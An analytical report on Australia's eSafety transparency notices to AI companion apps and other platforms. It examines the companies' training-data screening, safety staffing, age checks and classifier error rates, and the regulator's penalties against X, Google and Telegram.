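The three companies said they screened this material. Character.AI reported using classifiers and language analysis on the fine-tuning data for all its models. Chai said it removed harmful content before training and penalised "toxic outputs" with what it called a Family Friendly Score. Nomi said it used a classifier to look for child abuse and self-harm, but it did not mention pornography. It applied the classifier during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate or compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they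 prefer.

Chub AI was the only company that did not train on its users' chats. But it had fine-tuned 56% of its models on other data, and reported screening those data for new child abuse material in only 11% of cases. It did not screen them for self-harm or pornography.

eSafety's findings on fine-tuning are about what the companies kept out of the data. They contain very little on what the companies were training the models to achieve, which matters at least as much in a product that people can become attached to. Chai has been open about this elsewhere. In a company history on its website, Chai Research's *Strategic Round II*, it describes how in March 2023 it began training a reward model, which scores possible replies, "directly on user signals". The company credits this with a "huge boost" in the share of users who were still active after 30 days. A month earlier, it had replaced open-source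 models with its own because it wanted models adapted for "social and engagement purposes".

A company can remove all abusive text from its training data and still train a model to keep lonely people talking. eSafety's staff had considered this risk, since their briefing for the September meeting included a question about how Character.AI tracked dependency and unhealthy relationships. But none of the eight themes in the published report is about dependency. The closest topic it covers is whether companies told users how long they had been chatting, which Character.AI did for under-18s after an hour.

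### Staff, user reports and age checks

eSafety asked how many people were responsible for safety on 30 September 2025, and how many user reports the companies had confirmed as breaches of their terms of service during the three months. The figures are global.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not covered by its terms | 0 |
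| Confirmed reports: child abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not covered by its terms | 2 |

Character.AI's total of 37 people consisted of 11 contracted moderators, 5 employed moderators, 5 engineers and 16 others. It counted engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chai's total of 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety, and Chai apparently counted some people as fractions. The two totals are therefore not quite comparable, but the difference is too large to be explained by the counting method.

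Nomi had seven staff in total and said that they all spent time on safety, but that none were dedicated to it. That is unsurprising for a company of that size, but Nomi's service let users customise companions for sexual conversations.

The low numbers of user reports are much harder to interpret. eSafety counted only reports of conduct that broke a company's own terms, so a company with looser rules will record fewer breaches. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm. All 47 of its confirmed reports came from trusted flaggers, organisations or people with recognised expertise in harmful content, and all concerned drawings. Character.AI's much larger totals partly reflect its size and stricter rules, so they do not show that it was the most dangerous of the four.

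Character.AI's headcount may soon be out of date. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It has since chosen a buyer for its platform and AI models, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid just over US$32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The buyer says it is committed to maintaining safety standards, but eSafety's notices were non-periodic, so they do not require it to report how many of the 37 safety staff it keeps.

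To check users' ages, all four companies relied on app store ratings, on users declaring their own age at sign-up, or on both. eSafety pointed out that Apple's age restrictions applied only if a parent had switched on parental controls. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi said they permanently banned or suspended users they found to be under the minimum age, while Chai took no action against such users.

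eSafety's survey supports the conclusion that these checks did not work. It found that 2% of children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app intended for adults, which would be about 50,000 children across Australia. The survey does not show how many of them used Chai, Chub AI or Nomi for that purpose, but it is evidence from outside the companies that children were getting past such barriers.

Chub AI also told eSafety that from July 2025 it had completely blocked sexually explicit companions for everyone in Australia. But eSafety noted that before the company withdrew from the country, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message about legal restrictions that ended "Please use a VPN". A VPN gets around such a block by hiding the user's location. Chub AI's answer may have been literally true, but on its own it would have misled readers.

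### Red-teaming and safety frameworks

All four companies told eSafety they conducted red-teaming, but they differed in which models they covered. Character.AI said it regularly tested every model in use, and Chai said it tested each model before release and then the whole platform at intervals. Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of their models. eSafety called testing every model best practice, but accepted that small companies may lack the staff, skills or money to do so.

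The follow-up question, about what each company changed as a result, produced better information. Chub AI changed nothing during the reporting period. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm checks and had adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) to filter out child abuse content. Chai and Character.AI retrained their classifiers. Chai was also introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and child abuse.

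Nomi's statement about holding back models describes an event, so eSafety could ask which model failed, when, and on what test. A company that says only that it "conducts red-teaming regularly" has made a much less specific claim. For all four companies, eSafety's summary omits the details a safety researcher would ask for first, which are how many red-teaming attempts were made, who made them, and what share succeeded.

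eSafety also gave the companies a list of AI safety frameworks, meaning published sets of principles and controls for managing the risks of AI, and asked which they used. None used any of them. Character.AI added that its operations did "align with the underlying principles", even though it did not explicitly address every aspect of the frameworks.

This answer is the least informative in the report. Character.AI tried to soften its "No", but principles in such frameworks tend to be general, and almost any company with a safety team could make the same claim. A useful answer would have named a control from one of the frameworks and described how Character.AI carried it out. The question was also weak. "No" was not strong evidence of a gap, because a company can test its product carefully without adopting a published framework, and eSafety described its list as only a sample.

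### Models that other companies trained or run

Most of the models behind these services were not entirely the companies' own work. eSafety asked them to sort their models by origin:

| Type of model | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house ("proprietary") | 33% | 44% | 0% | 17% |
| Commercial, unmodified | 0% | 22% | 0% | 67% |
| Commercial, already fine-tuned | 52% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
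| Fine-tuned and shared by volunteers | 15% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

Character.AI began by building its own models but later moved away from doing so. In a 2024 statement quoted on Willison's blog, the company said it saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs" (large language models) alongside its own, because many more had become available. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, later told Wired that it relied more than ever on open-source models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

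Knowing what a model was trained on matters for child safety, because even a model trained only on innocent pictures of children and legal adult pornography may be able to combine the two. A company that downloads a finished model may have no way of knowing what its developer trained it on, so eSafety's findings on the original training data cover only in-house models. These were a minority at all four companies. Character.AI reported screening the data for 79% of its in-house models and Chai for 75%, or roughly a quarter of all the models Character.AI used and a third of all those Chai used.

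An "in-house" model could still be one that someone else had initially trained. The notices defined a proprietary model as one developed and trained by a company for its exclusive use. Nomi put 17% of its models in this category, but also told eSafety that "we do not do any initial training". Its answers about training data therefore covered only the fine-tuning. eSafety considers companies fully responsible for their proprietary models, including the training data, but Nomi could hardly account for data that someone else had chosen.

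Character.AI had a similar difficulty with an in-house model that does not work with text. The company said it had used datasets that "other industry participants" had already cleaned of harmful material, including known child abuse images. The published report does not name those participants or describe what they did, and Character.AI did not report using hash-matching to check their work.

eSafety's response to the problem is sensible as far as it goes. It holds that whoever trained a model, the company offering it to the public can still fine-tune it, filter prompts and check outputs. That is why Chub AI's lack of output checks was so serious. The company had not trained any of its models from the beginning and had no answer about their original training data, so checking what came out of them was one of the few safeguards entirely within its control.

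The argument is weaker when another company also runs the model. Chai relied on what it called an external partner to host one of its proprietary models and "implement safety mechanisms". Chai said that the partner checked prompts, which led to harmful outputs "being blocked at the infrastructure level", but did not check the outputs themselves. eSafety could hold Chai responsible for the truth of this answer, but it had sent no notice to the partner, so it was relying on Chai's account of safeguards that another company operated. It also did not publish the partner's name.

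eSafety could have got further by asking for things that Chai should have had. These include the terms of its contract with the host, any records the host was obliged to provide, and what Chai did to confirm that the filter was working. It had also asked all four companies for the names and version numbers of their models, but published only the types. With the names, outside researchers could have looked up the original developers' safety tests, or downloaded the volunteer-made models that Chub AI used and tested them directly.

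Chai could test the hosted model without access to the partner's computers, by sending it difficult prompts and reading the replies. It told eSafety that it regularly red-teamed "all models currently in production". If that is true, it should have had test results for the hosted model, but eSafety's summary includes none.

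## Refusals, late answers and penalties

All four AI companion companies answered their notices, and eSafety has not disciplined any of them over a reply. By mid-April 2026, eSafety had acted on only four notices, two given to X and one each to Google and Telegram. Each time, it acted because the company's reply was late or inadequate, not because the company protected users poorly.

### The enforcement ladder

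The mildest formal response is a warning, the first option listed in eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024). In a warning, eSafety records the breach and tells the company not to repeat it. eSafety can also publish a service provider notification, as it does when a company falls short of the Expectations. A notification has no further consequences under the Act, as the Federal Court judge Michael Wheelahan noted in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024).

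The next step is an infringement notice, which works more like an offer to settle than a fine. An authorised officer can issue one without going to court if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law. The company has 28 days to pay, ask for more time or ask eSafety to withdraw the notice. If it pays, it admits nothing and eSafety cannot sue it over the same conduct. If it does not pay, it owes nothing yet, because infringement notices "do not create enforceable liabilities", in Wheelahan's words.

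eSafety has to bring a civil penalty case to force a company to pay. A judge then decides whether the company broke the law and how much it owes. eSafety does not have to start with a warning, then issue an infringement notice, and only then go to court. On 3 October 2023 it warned Google and gave X an infringement notice, although both companies had failed to comply for the first time and in the same round of notices.

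### X's missing answers

The X case began on 22 February 2023, when eSafety sent Twitter a notice containing 31 questions about child sexual abuse and gave it 35 days to reply. eSafety had sent a draft nine days earlier, and Twitter had confirmed that Twitter, Inc. was the right legal entity to receive the notice. Twitter, Inc. ceased to exist on 15 March, two weeks before the deadline, when it merged into X Corp., a company with the same ultimate owners.

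X's lawyers sent a report on the day of the deadline. They said in a covering letter that some data were unavailable and that the company would welcome follow-up questions. eSafety judged the answers to 14 of the 31 questions inadequate, and recorded in its *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023) that X had left some boxes blank. According to eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short*, the inadequate answers included those on how many safety and public policy staff remained after the job cuts that followed Twitter's change of ownership.

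eSafety sent follow-up questions on 6 April, and X filled the gaps on 5 May. The new answers weakened X's legal position. eSafety concluded from them that X had held much of the information in March and could have supplied it on time.

The infringement notice of 3 October was for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of the 37 days it took X to complete its answers. X asked eSafety to withdraw it, replace it with a warning or charge for a single day, arguing that it had already answered as fully as it could. eSafety refused, and on 10 November X went to court instead of paying. On 21 December eSafety started its own case, alleging that X had left some questions unanswered and had failed to answer others "truthfully and accurately". That case had to wait for the outcome of X's.

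### Whether the duty survived the merger

X mainly argued that the duty to answer ended when Twitter, Inc. ceased to exist. The Act requires the "person" who receives a notice to comply with it. eSafety had given the notice to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed when the answers were due, and had never given one to X Corp.

Wheelahan rejected this argument in October 2024. Under an Australian statute, the law of the place where a foreign company is incorporated governs questions about its legal status, and X Corp. was incorporated in Nevada. Nevada's merger law gives the surviving company "all of the liabilities" of the company it absorbs. The outcome depended on whether "liabilities" meant only debts, as X argued, or also covered duties such as answering a regulator.

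Each side called an American lawyer as an expert. X's witness argued that the word referred to money, drawing an analogy with Nevada's casino rules, under which a gaming licence does not automatically pass to another company in a merger. Wheelahan found that gaming had no connection with the case. He preferred the evidence of eSafety's witness, who argued that the law was meant to stop obligations from disappearing when companies merge. The judge thought this purpose especially important because a Nevada merger is mostly a private act, with little oversight by courts or regulators. An earlier Nevada statute had referred to "restrictions, disabilities and duties", and its history suggested that the legislature wanted to modernise the wording without changing its substance much.

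X also had two fallback arguments. The first was that eSafety had extended the original deadline to 5 May by giving X until then to answer the follow-up questions. Wheelahan disagreed, because eSafety had written those questions assuming X had already replied, and was asking it to explain the gaps. The second argument was that the infringement notice left out where the breach took place, which the law required it to state. The judge agreed, rejecting eSafety's theory that the "place" was the report itself, but upheld the notice because the omission could not have harmed X.

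X's merger argument had some merit, because eSafety learned of the merger on 20 April 2023 and could have sent X Corp. a new notice. But X's lawyers had told eSafety that all of Twitter's liabilities had passed to X Corp., and the merger agreement expressly transferred "obligations and duties". A win for X might also have let other companies escape a notice by reorganising before the deadline. eSafety called this a "concerning precedent" in a comment quoted in AAP's *X Corp loses court challenge over child abuse notice*.

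X appealed, and The Nightly's *Elon Musk's X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner* reported that its barrister, Bret Walker, again argued that the obligation had not survived the merger. According to Sinha's *X loses appeal against Australia's online-safety regulator* (2025), the Full Federal Court held on 31 July 2025 that the notice bound X despite the merger. The court rejected every ground of appeal and ordered X to pay eSafety's costs.

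### The penalty X agreed to

X then settled, admitting that it had left five questions or sub-questions blank and had answered 25 others less fully than it could have. X and eSafety agreed on a penalty of A$650,000, which the court approved on 21 May 2026. X also had to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs in three related cases.

A judge may approve an agreed penalty only if it is appropriate. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Wheelahan (2026) started from a maximum of A$687,500. He accepted in X's favour that the breach was fairly short, that it concerned the first such notice Twitter had received, and that answering took considerable work because the information was sensitive and because of the way X stored its data. He still approved a sum near the maximum, so that it would deter a company of X's size and be "not simply a cost of doing business".

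X admitted leaving answers out but not giving false ones. The court's declaration does not include the allegation about truthfulness, so the case does not settle how wrong an answer must be before a company is liable for it. X had given at least one wrong answer, about detecting livestreamed abuse. After eSafety published its findings in October 2023, X told the regulator that the answer was inaccurate because of an "inadvertent error", and eSafety published a corrected version.

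The public still cannot read X's full answers. Wheelahan ordered that they stay confidential because they describe how X detects abuse material and could help offenders avoid detection.

### Google's warning and X's answers about hate

Google received only a formal warning for its answers to the February 2023 questions. It had given generic answers to specific questions and combined figures where eSafety had asked about individual services, according to InnovationAus' *Twitter fined, Google warned over eSafety reporting*. In the *Formal Warning to Google LLC* (2023), eSafety found that Google had been capable of answering properly. eSafety considered X's failure more serious because X had left boxes blank.

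Even after the warning, eSafety did not get every figure it wanted. In 2023 Google had not provided the median time it took to act on user reports of abuse, and in the first periodic report it again gave no such time for YouTube. eSafety's April 2026 list of enforcement actions shows no further action against Google. Either eSafety accepted that Google could not produce the figure, or it decided not to pursue the matter.

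X's second failure concerned the online hate notice of 21 June 2023. eSafety granted two extensions, which gave X 57 days to reply, and X replied on the last day. eSafety found that X had answered 14 questions inaccurately, irrelevantly or with significant gaps. X supplied more information on 20 October, 64 days after the extended deadline. This time eSafety only published a notification, *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2024), in which it explained that it had taken account of X's attempt to fill the gaps.

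It is hard to see why that attempt earned X leniency in only one case. X had also filled the gaps in its February answers, and more quickly. At A$16,500 a day, a 64-day delay would have cost more than A$1 million. The blank boxes may explain the difference, since eSafety does not mention any in the hate case. Even so, a company could not easily predict the penalty for a poor answer from these two decisions.

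### Telegram's late reply

In March 2024 eSafety sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to six companies, with a deadline of 6 May. Telegram did not answer until 13 October, 160 days late. In February 2025 eSafety gave Telegram an infringement notice for A$957,780. According to eSafety's *Australia takes enforcement action against Telegram for serious delay*, the regulator could have set a higher sum but took into account that Telegram had become more cooperative after the deadline.

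Telegram called the penalty "unfair and disproportionate", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia eSafety commission fines Telegram for delayed response*. It said it had answered every question and that the penalty concerned only how long it took. That objection is fair if the sole purpose of a notice is to obtain information, but the delay held up eSafety's published findings, and Google, Meta, WhatsApp and Reddit had not needed the extra five months. eSafety left X, the sixth recipient, out of the findings because X had challenged its notice in a tribunal.

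On 15 April 2025 Telegram asked the Federal Court to review the notice. According to eSafety's later summary, Telegram argued that the notice was addressed to Telegram FZ-LLC, which did not provide the Telegram app, and that eSafety had not properly "given" it. *Telegram ends challenge to penalty imposed by Australia's online-safety regulator* (Panichi, 2025) reports that Telegram withdrew the challenge on 14 November. The court therefore never ruled on it. eSafety said it was considering how to enforce the notice. Five months later, its budget brief still recorded the sum as unpaid and mentioned no court case to recover a penalty.

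In July 2026 eSafety took Telegram's provider to court for allegedly failing to detect and remove terrorist videos. The case concerns an enforceable standard, not the transparency notice. It was still running in November, when the court barred publication of some identities and confidential information for ten years (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*).

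### What a company is capable of answering

Section 57 requires a company to comply with a notice "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". X broke this rule because it had information in March 2023 that it did not provide until May, and the best evidence of this was its later answers.

The rule is much more lenient toward a company that never collected a figure. Apple had not tracked its users' complaints about child abuse, so it had no number to report. It therefore probably did not break section 57, and it is not on eSafety's list of enforcement actions. A company that keeps no count of complaints may fall short of the Expectations on record keeping and still answer a notice lawfully by saying it has no count.

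This gives companies an incentive not to measure their response times. A company that measures them must disclose them, however bad they are, or risk a penalty, whereas not measuring them risks only some bad publicity.

Many cases will fall between X's and Apple's. A company may keep raw logs from which an engineer could calculate the figure in a week, or in three months. Google wrote that it lacked "readily available data" on YouTube's response times, but it may still have been able to produce them. Chai's duty to describe its hosting partner's filters might depend on what it could demand from the partner under their contract.

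The X case did not settle how much effort the law requires. Wheelahan observed that capability could have been "an evaluative issue" and argued at length, but X's admission made that unnecessary. In their agreement, the parties treated the way X stored its data as a reason to reduce the penalty, but not as an excuse for the missing answers. If other judges take the same view, a company with badly organised records will still have to search them.

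A company's excuse that it has no figure becomes less convincing under periodic notices, because the company knows it will face the same question again and can start counting, as Apple said it would. But section 57 does not expressly require a company to become capable of answering, and a judge might not penalise one that still had no figure by its fourth report.

### Whether the penalties deter

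When eSafety announced the periodic notices in July 2024, it warned of penalties of up to A$782,500 a day, in eSafety's *Tech giants to face uncomfortable truths*. Neither X nor Telegram has come close to paying that:

| | X (February 2023 notice) | Telegram (March 2024 notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 37 days | 160 days |
| Infringement notice | A$610,500 | A$957,780 |
| Infringement notice per day of delay | A$16,500 | A$5,986 |
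| Maximum court penalty for one contravention | A$687,500 | A$782,500 |
| Theoretical maximum if each day counted separately | A$25.4 million | A$125.2 million |
| Penalty ordered by a court | A$650,000 | None by April 2026 |

Averaged over its 160-day delay, Telegram's A$957,780 penalty was less than 1% of the advertised daily maximum. eSafety seems to have charged it for only part of the delay. X's daily rate was 2.4% of the maximum for one contravention. The same share of Telegram's maximum is A$18,780 a day, and Telegram's penalty equals exactly 51 days at that rate. A penalty for all 160 days would have been about A$3 million.

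The X case also casts doubt on whether the maximum penalty applies to each day of a breach. eSafety and X agreed that A$687,500 was the most X could owe for the whole 37-day breach, and Wheelahan accepted this. Because nobody argued the point, another judge could still count each day separately. But if a court treated Telegram's late reply as a single breach, it could order at most A$782,500. That is less than the infringement notice Telegram declined to pay, so eSafety would have little to gain by suing.

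Refusing to pay the infringement notice in 2023 cost X little. The court penalty was only A$39,500 more than the notice, or A$139,500 more including X's contribution to eSafety's costs. X also had to pay its own lawyers, but it kept the money for another two and a half years and had a chance of owing nothing.

The sums are tiny beside the companies' revenue. The court penalty against X was worth about US$465,000, according to Newsday. That is roughly 48 minutes of Twitter's revenue in 2021, its last full year as a listed company, when it took in US$5.08 billion. X's revenue has since fallen, but even at half the 2021 level the penalty would equal less than two hours of revenue. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, put its 2024 revenue at more than US$1 billion, which would make its unpaid infringement notice worth at most five and a half hours of revenue.

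Wheelahan wanted the penalty to be more than a cost of doing business, but he could not exceed the legal maximum. That maximum, A$825,000 by April 2026, could ruin a company like Nomi, which has seven staff. A flat limit therefore deters small companies far more than large ones. In its brief, eSafety supports a 2024 review's recommendation to strengthen its powers, and the law Parliament passed in November 2026 raises the penalties.

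Enforcement was also slow. X's penalty came 39 months after the notice. eSafety took seven months to issue the infringement notice, X's court challenge and appeal took another 21, and the agreed penalty followed almost ten months later. Some of this time was spent testing a new law. The courts have now decided that a merger does not end the duty to answer, so the next company cannot use that argument to delay a penalty for two years. But companies can raise other arguments, and some succeed. In August 2026 X persuaded the Federal Court that a separate safety standard did not apply to it, as Information Age reported.

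Most companies answer despite the weak penalties. By mid-April 2026, eSafety had given 31 notices, not counting four gaming notices it had only just sent. It took action over four of the 31, and X challenged another in the tribunal. Companies answered the other 26 well enough that eSafety took no formal action, although some answers had large gaps.

That record does not prove that fear of a fine made the companies answer. Replying is usually cheaper than going to court, and a refusal attracts publicity. eSafety also enforces the codes and standards, for which its brief gives a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million, 60 times the maximum for breaching the duty to answer. A large company has good reason to stay on reasonable terms with a regulator that can seek a penalty that large.

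The infringement notices did not produce the missing answers. X finished answering its February 2023 notice five months before it received an infringement notice, and Telegram replied about four months before it received its own. Because X had already answered, the long court case delayed only its punishment.

Penalties matter more for companies that would benefit from delay. A large platform loses very little by keeping an embarrassing answer from the regulator for five months, and the companies most tempted to do so are probably those with the worst answers. X was slow to give a proper account of its remaining safety staff in 2023, and the figures eSafety published the following January showed how deeply the company had cut its safety staff.

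## How far the answers can be trusted

eSafety did not check whether the AI companion companies had told it the truth. In the report it published in March 2026, eSafety stated that it "did not conduct technical tests or independent research to verify claims". It expected the companies to answer truthfully, and it did not comment on how effective their safety tools were. Even the existence of Character.AI's output classifiers therefore rests on the company's word.

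eSafety did compare some answers with what anyone could look up. It read the companies' terms of service and found that Nomi's did not specifically prohibit people from generating child abuse material. Chai reported that from 8 March 2026 it no longer gave free access to its app in Australia, and eSafety noted that people could still download the app and pay for a subscription. Checks like these are cheap, but they reach only the parts of a service that are visible from outside.

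An answer can be false, as X's answer about livestreamed abuse was. It can also be true but uninformative, or informative but impossible to compare with other companies' answers. Penalties can deter false answers, but how informative and comparable the answers are depends mostly on what eSafety asks.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s produced a figure that was accurate but not very informative. By mid-December 2025, days after the ban began, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Inman Grant, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, called this "a stunning success" and noted that Australia has 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. Because there were nearly twice as many accounts as children, the figure cannot be a count of children who lost access. Mediaweek's *esafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) reports that eSafety later stressed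 that the figure did not prove any platform had complied with the law, and that a "substantial proportion" of under-16s still had access.

### The error-rate question

eSafety came closest to asking whether the companies' safety tools worked when it asked for the error rate and confidence score of each one. The notices defined the error rate as the percentage of a tool's predictions that are wrong. They defined the confidence score as a numerical estimate of the probability that a given prediction is right. eSafety received these replies:

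- Chub AI had neither figure for any of its tools.
- Nomi said that the figures for some tools had been available more than a year earlier, but that it no longer recorded them. For other tools it did not know them. In some cases it pointed to red-teaming as a way of verifying the tool.
- Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low, depending on the tool. It gave no confidence scores, explaining that its systems are often "binary or heuristic-based", meaning that they return a yes or no, or follow a rule of thumb.
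- Character.AI said that its monitoring methods did not translate into either figure. It relied instead on prevalence testing, measurements of precision and recall, the rates at which its classifiers filtered material, and red-teaming.

Nobody could judge the tools from these replies. Chub AI's reply contains no measurements. Nomi could at least have supplied its old figures, although they would have described older versions of its service. Chai's "low" could mean an error rate of 1% or 20%, and eSafety did not publish which tools received which rating.

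Character.AI named the right measures, precision and recall, but eSafety's summary contains no values for them. Either the company did not supply any or eSafety left them out. It is also odd that Character.AI could not produce an error rate. To measure precision and recall, a company has people label a sample of messages as harmful or harmless and compares their labels with the classifier's decisions. If the sample represents ordinary use, the same comparison gives an error rate.

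### What would show that a tool works

Even a complete set of error rates would have told eSafety very little. Harmful messages are rare, so a tool can have a tiny error rate while missing every one of them. Suppose that people send a chatbot 100,000 messages, of which 100 express suicidal thoughts, and compare two tools:

| | Tool that never flags anything | Tool that flags 160 messages |
|---|---|---|
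| Suicidal messages caught | 0 | 80 |
| Suicidal messages missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 80 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | Undefined, as there are no flags | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the tool flags. Both tools make 100 mistakes, and only recall shows that one of them is useless. eSafety would also need to know precision, because a tool can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

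A tool's confidence score is weak evidence of its accuracy because the tool itself produces the score. A score of 90% is informative only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten of the messages with that score are harmful.

Recall is hard to measure. Staff can estimate a tool's precision by reviewing a sample of the messages it flagged, but to estimate its recall they have to look for the ones it missed. In the example, only 20 of the 99,840 unflagged messages are suicidal, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A company could instead run the tool on test messages already known to be harmful. The result would depend on how closely those messages resemble what users write, so eSafety would have to supply the test or at least ask who wrote it.

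Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose a check that takes less work because it uses records platforms already keep. All three work at Meta, and their proposal is theoretical. When a platform restores a post on appeal, using the same evidence and rules, it admits the removal was wrong. The number of wrongful removals is therefore at least the number of such successful appeals, even if most people never appeal.

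In one example, a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal was an admission of error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform missed its target of 3% or less. It still missed the target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as goodwill.

By the same reasoning, the number of items a platform removed only after a confirmed report is a minimum for what its filter missed. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography in three months. If each report concerned a different message that the company's filters should have stopped, the filters missed at least 3,164 messages. But eSafety's summary does not separate reports about the chatbots' messages from reports about characters or other material that people had made, so outsiders cannot calculate this minimum without the answer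 to a more precise question.

The method can show that a result is bad but not that it is good, because a lack of appeals or reports may just mean that complaining is difficult, as it was on Google Messages. It also requires a target that the company set in advance, which a regulator could request in a notice.

### Percentages of a handful of models

eSafety asked each AI companion company how many models it used, but published only percentages. These are precise enough to suggest what the totals were. By origin, Nomi's models were split into shares of 17%, 67% and 17%, and the smallest number of models that could produce those shares is six. The same arithmetic for the other companies gives:

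| Company | Smallest total that fits | In-house | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, already fine-tuned | Fine-tuned by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomi | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chai | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Chub AI | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Character.AI | 27 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 4 |

These totals are inferences, and larger totals could also fit, such as 12 for Nomi. The evidence is strongest for Chai, which told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models. eSafety put the share of models that Chai did not host at 11%, and one model is 11% of the total only if there are nine.

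The figures for Character.AI match less closely. eSafety reported that the company had screened the training data for 79% of its in-house models, but seven out of nine is 78%. eSafety's three percentages for those models add up to 101%, so it may have rounded one of them wrongly.

Nomi reportedly had no output checks for new child abuse material on 50% of its models, which probably means three models. Chub AI had probably fine-tuned five of its nine models and screened the data for one of those five. eSafety described this as 11% of the fine-tuned models, but one in five is 20%, so the 11% is probably a share of all nine.

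With so few models, a company can change its percentage a lot by adding or dropping one. The percentage also counts every model equally, regardless of how many conversations each one handles. Nomi's main in-house model was among those with no output check for pornography. If most people talked to that model, most conversations went unchecked, however many other models had a filter. eSafety could have avoided this problem by asking what share of messages passed through each check.

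Converting the percentages into models also shows how much depends on eSafety's contradiction about Nomi's output checks:

| Nomi models with output checks | According to the main text | According to the chart's description |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Pornography | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| New child abuse material | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Nomi had either checked all but one of its models for self-harm or checked only one. The row on child abuse material slightly favours the chart's description, because it would be strange for a company to check more of its models for legal pornography than for illegal material. But this is not decisive, because four of the six models were commercial and may have come with their own filters. eSafety would probably have noticed the contradiction if it had published the number of models.

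### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a theory about when companies will reveal bad news even though the law doesn't require it. In a hypothetical chatbot example, five companies have filters with a recall of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Each company can prove its figure or stay silent, but cannot lie.

If all five stay silent, customers will assume that each has the average, 50%. The companies at 90% and 70% therefore gain by proving that they are better. Customers can then work out that the remaining three average 30%, so the company at 50% publishes too. That lowers the average of the silent companies to 20%, so the company at 30% also publishes. Only the worst company is left, and customers can tell it is the worst because it is the only one still silent. Economists call this "unravelling".

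Customers can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if companies cannot lie. If a company whose true figure is 10% can announce 90%, customers have no reason to believe any company, and one that really has 90% gains nothing by publishing its figure. A legal duty to answer forces every company to make a claim, but it does not help honest companies prove that their claims are true.

The theory also assumes that customers know each company has a figure to reveal. Chub AI answered that it had no error rates. It may never have tested its list of banned words, or it may have tested the list, found that it worked badly and hidden the result, in which case its answer would be a lie. A reader couldn't tell which from the answer. Nomi admitted that it used to have figures for some of its tools, so eSafety could reasonably ask Nomi for the last ones it recorded and why it stopped.

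A sceptical reader can assume a vague answer has the worst meaning it could honestly have, which gives companies a reason to be precise. Readers can't do this with Chai's ratings, because neither eSafety's summary nor its definitions give the boundary between "low" and "medium".

Companies have little reason to invent faults, so their answers to the notices are better evidence of missing safeguards than of working ones. eSafety said in its press release that none of the four apps had "any meaningful age checks", a conclusion based largely on the companies' own admissions.

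### What audits of European reports found

Researchers can check compelled reports more thoroughly in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act makes large platforms report the same activity twice. Platforms publish regular transparency reports with totals, and they also submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database for each moderation decision that affects a user. If the totals don't match the database, either one of them is wrong or the platform counted different things in each.

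*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared eight social media platforms' entries in the database with their own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies in how they described their use of automation. X was also inconsistent on several other points. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined 131 million statements of reasons from November 2023 and concluded that compliance remained problematic because the database's structure left so much to the platforms' discretion.

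The European Commission tried to solve such problems with common templates and binding instructions, which applied from July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports under the new rules against 630 million database statements from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some gave different information in their reports and in the database because they followed different procedures for each.

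YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month, Trujillo and colleagues found 1.65 reported users for every possible user. Google wrote in its report that the number of users should not generally exceed the population plus businesses. It attributed possible double counting to the difficulty of following people across devices while protecting their privacy, although the figures covered people who had signed in. The researchers needed only official statistics and simple arithmetic to find the discrepancy, and eSafety could check some of the numbers it receives in the same way.

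Much like eSafety's question about error rates, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define it by the outcome of complaints, in which case nobody could use complaints to check the reported accuracy. The Act also doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so readers have no target to compare the result with.

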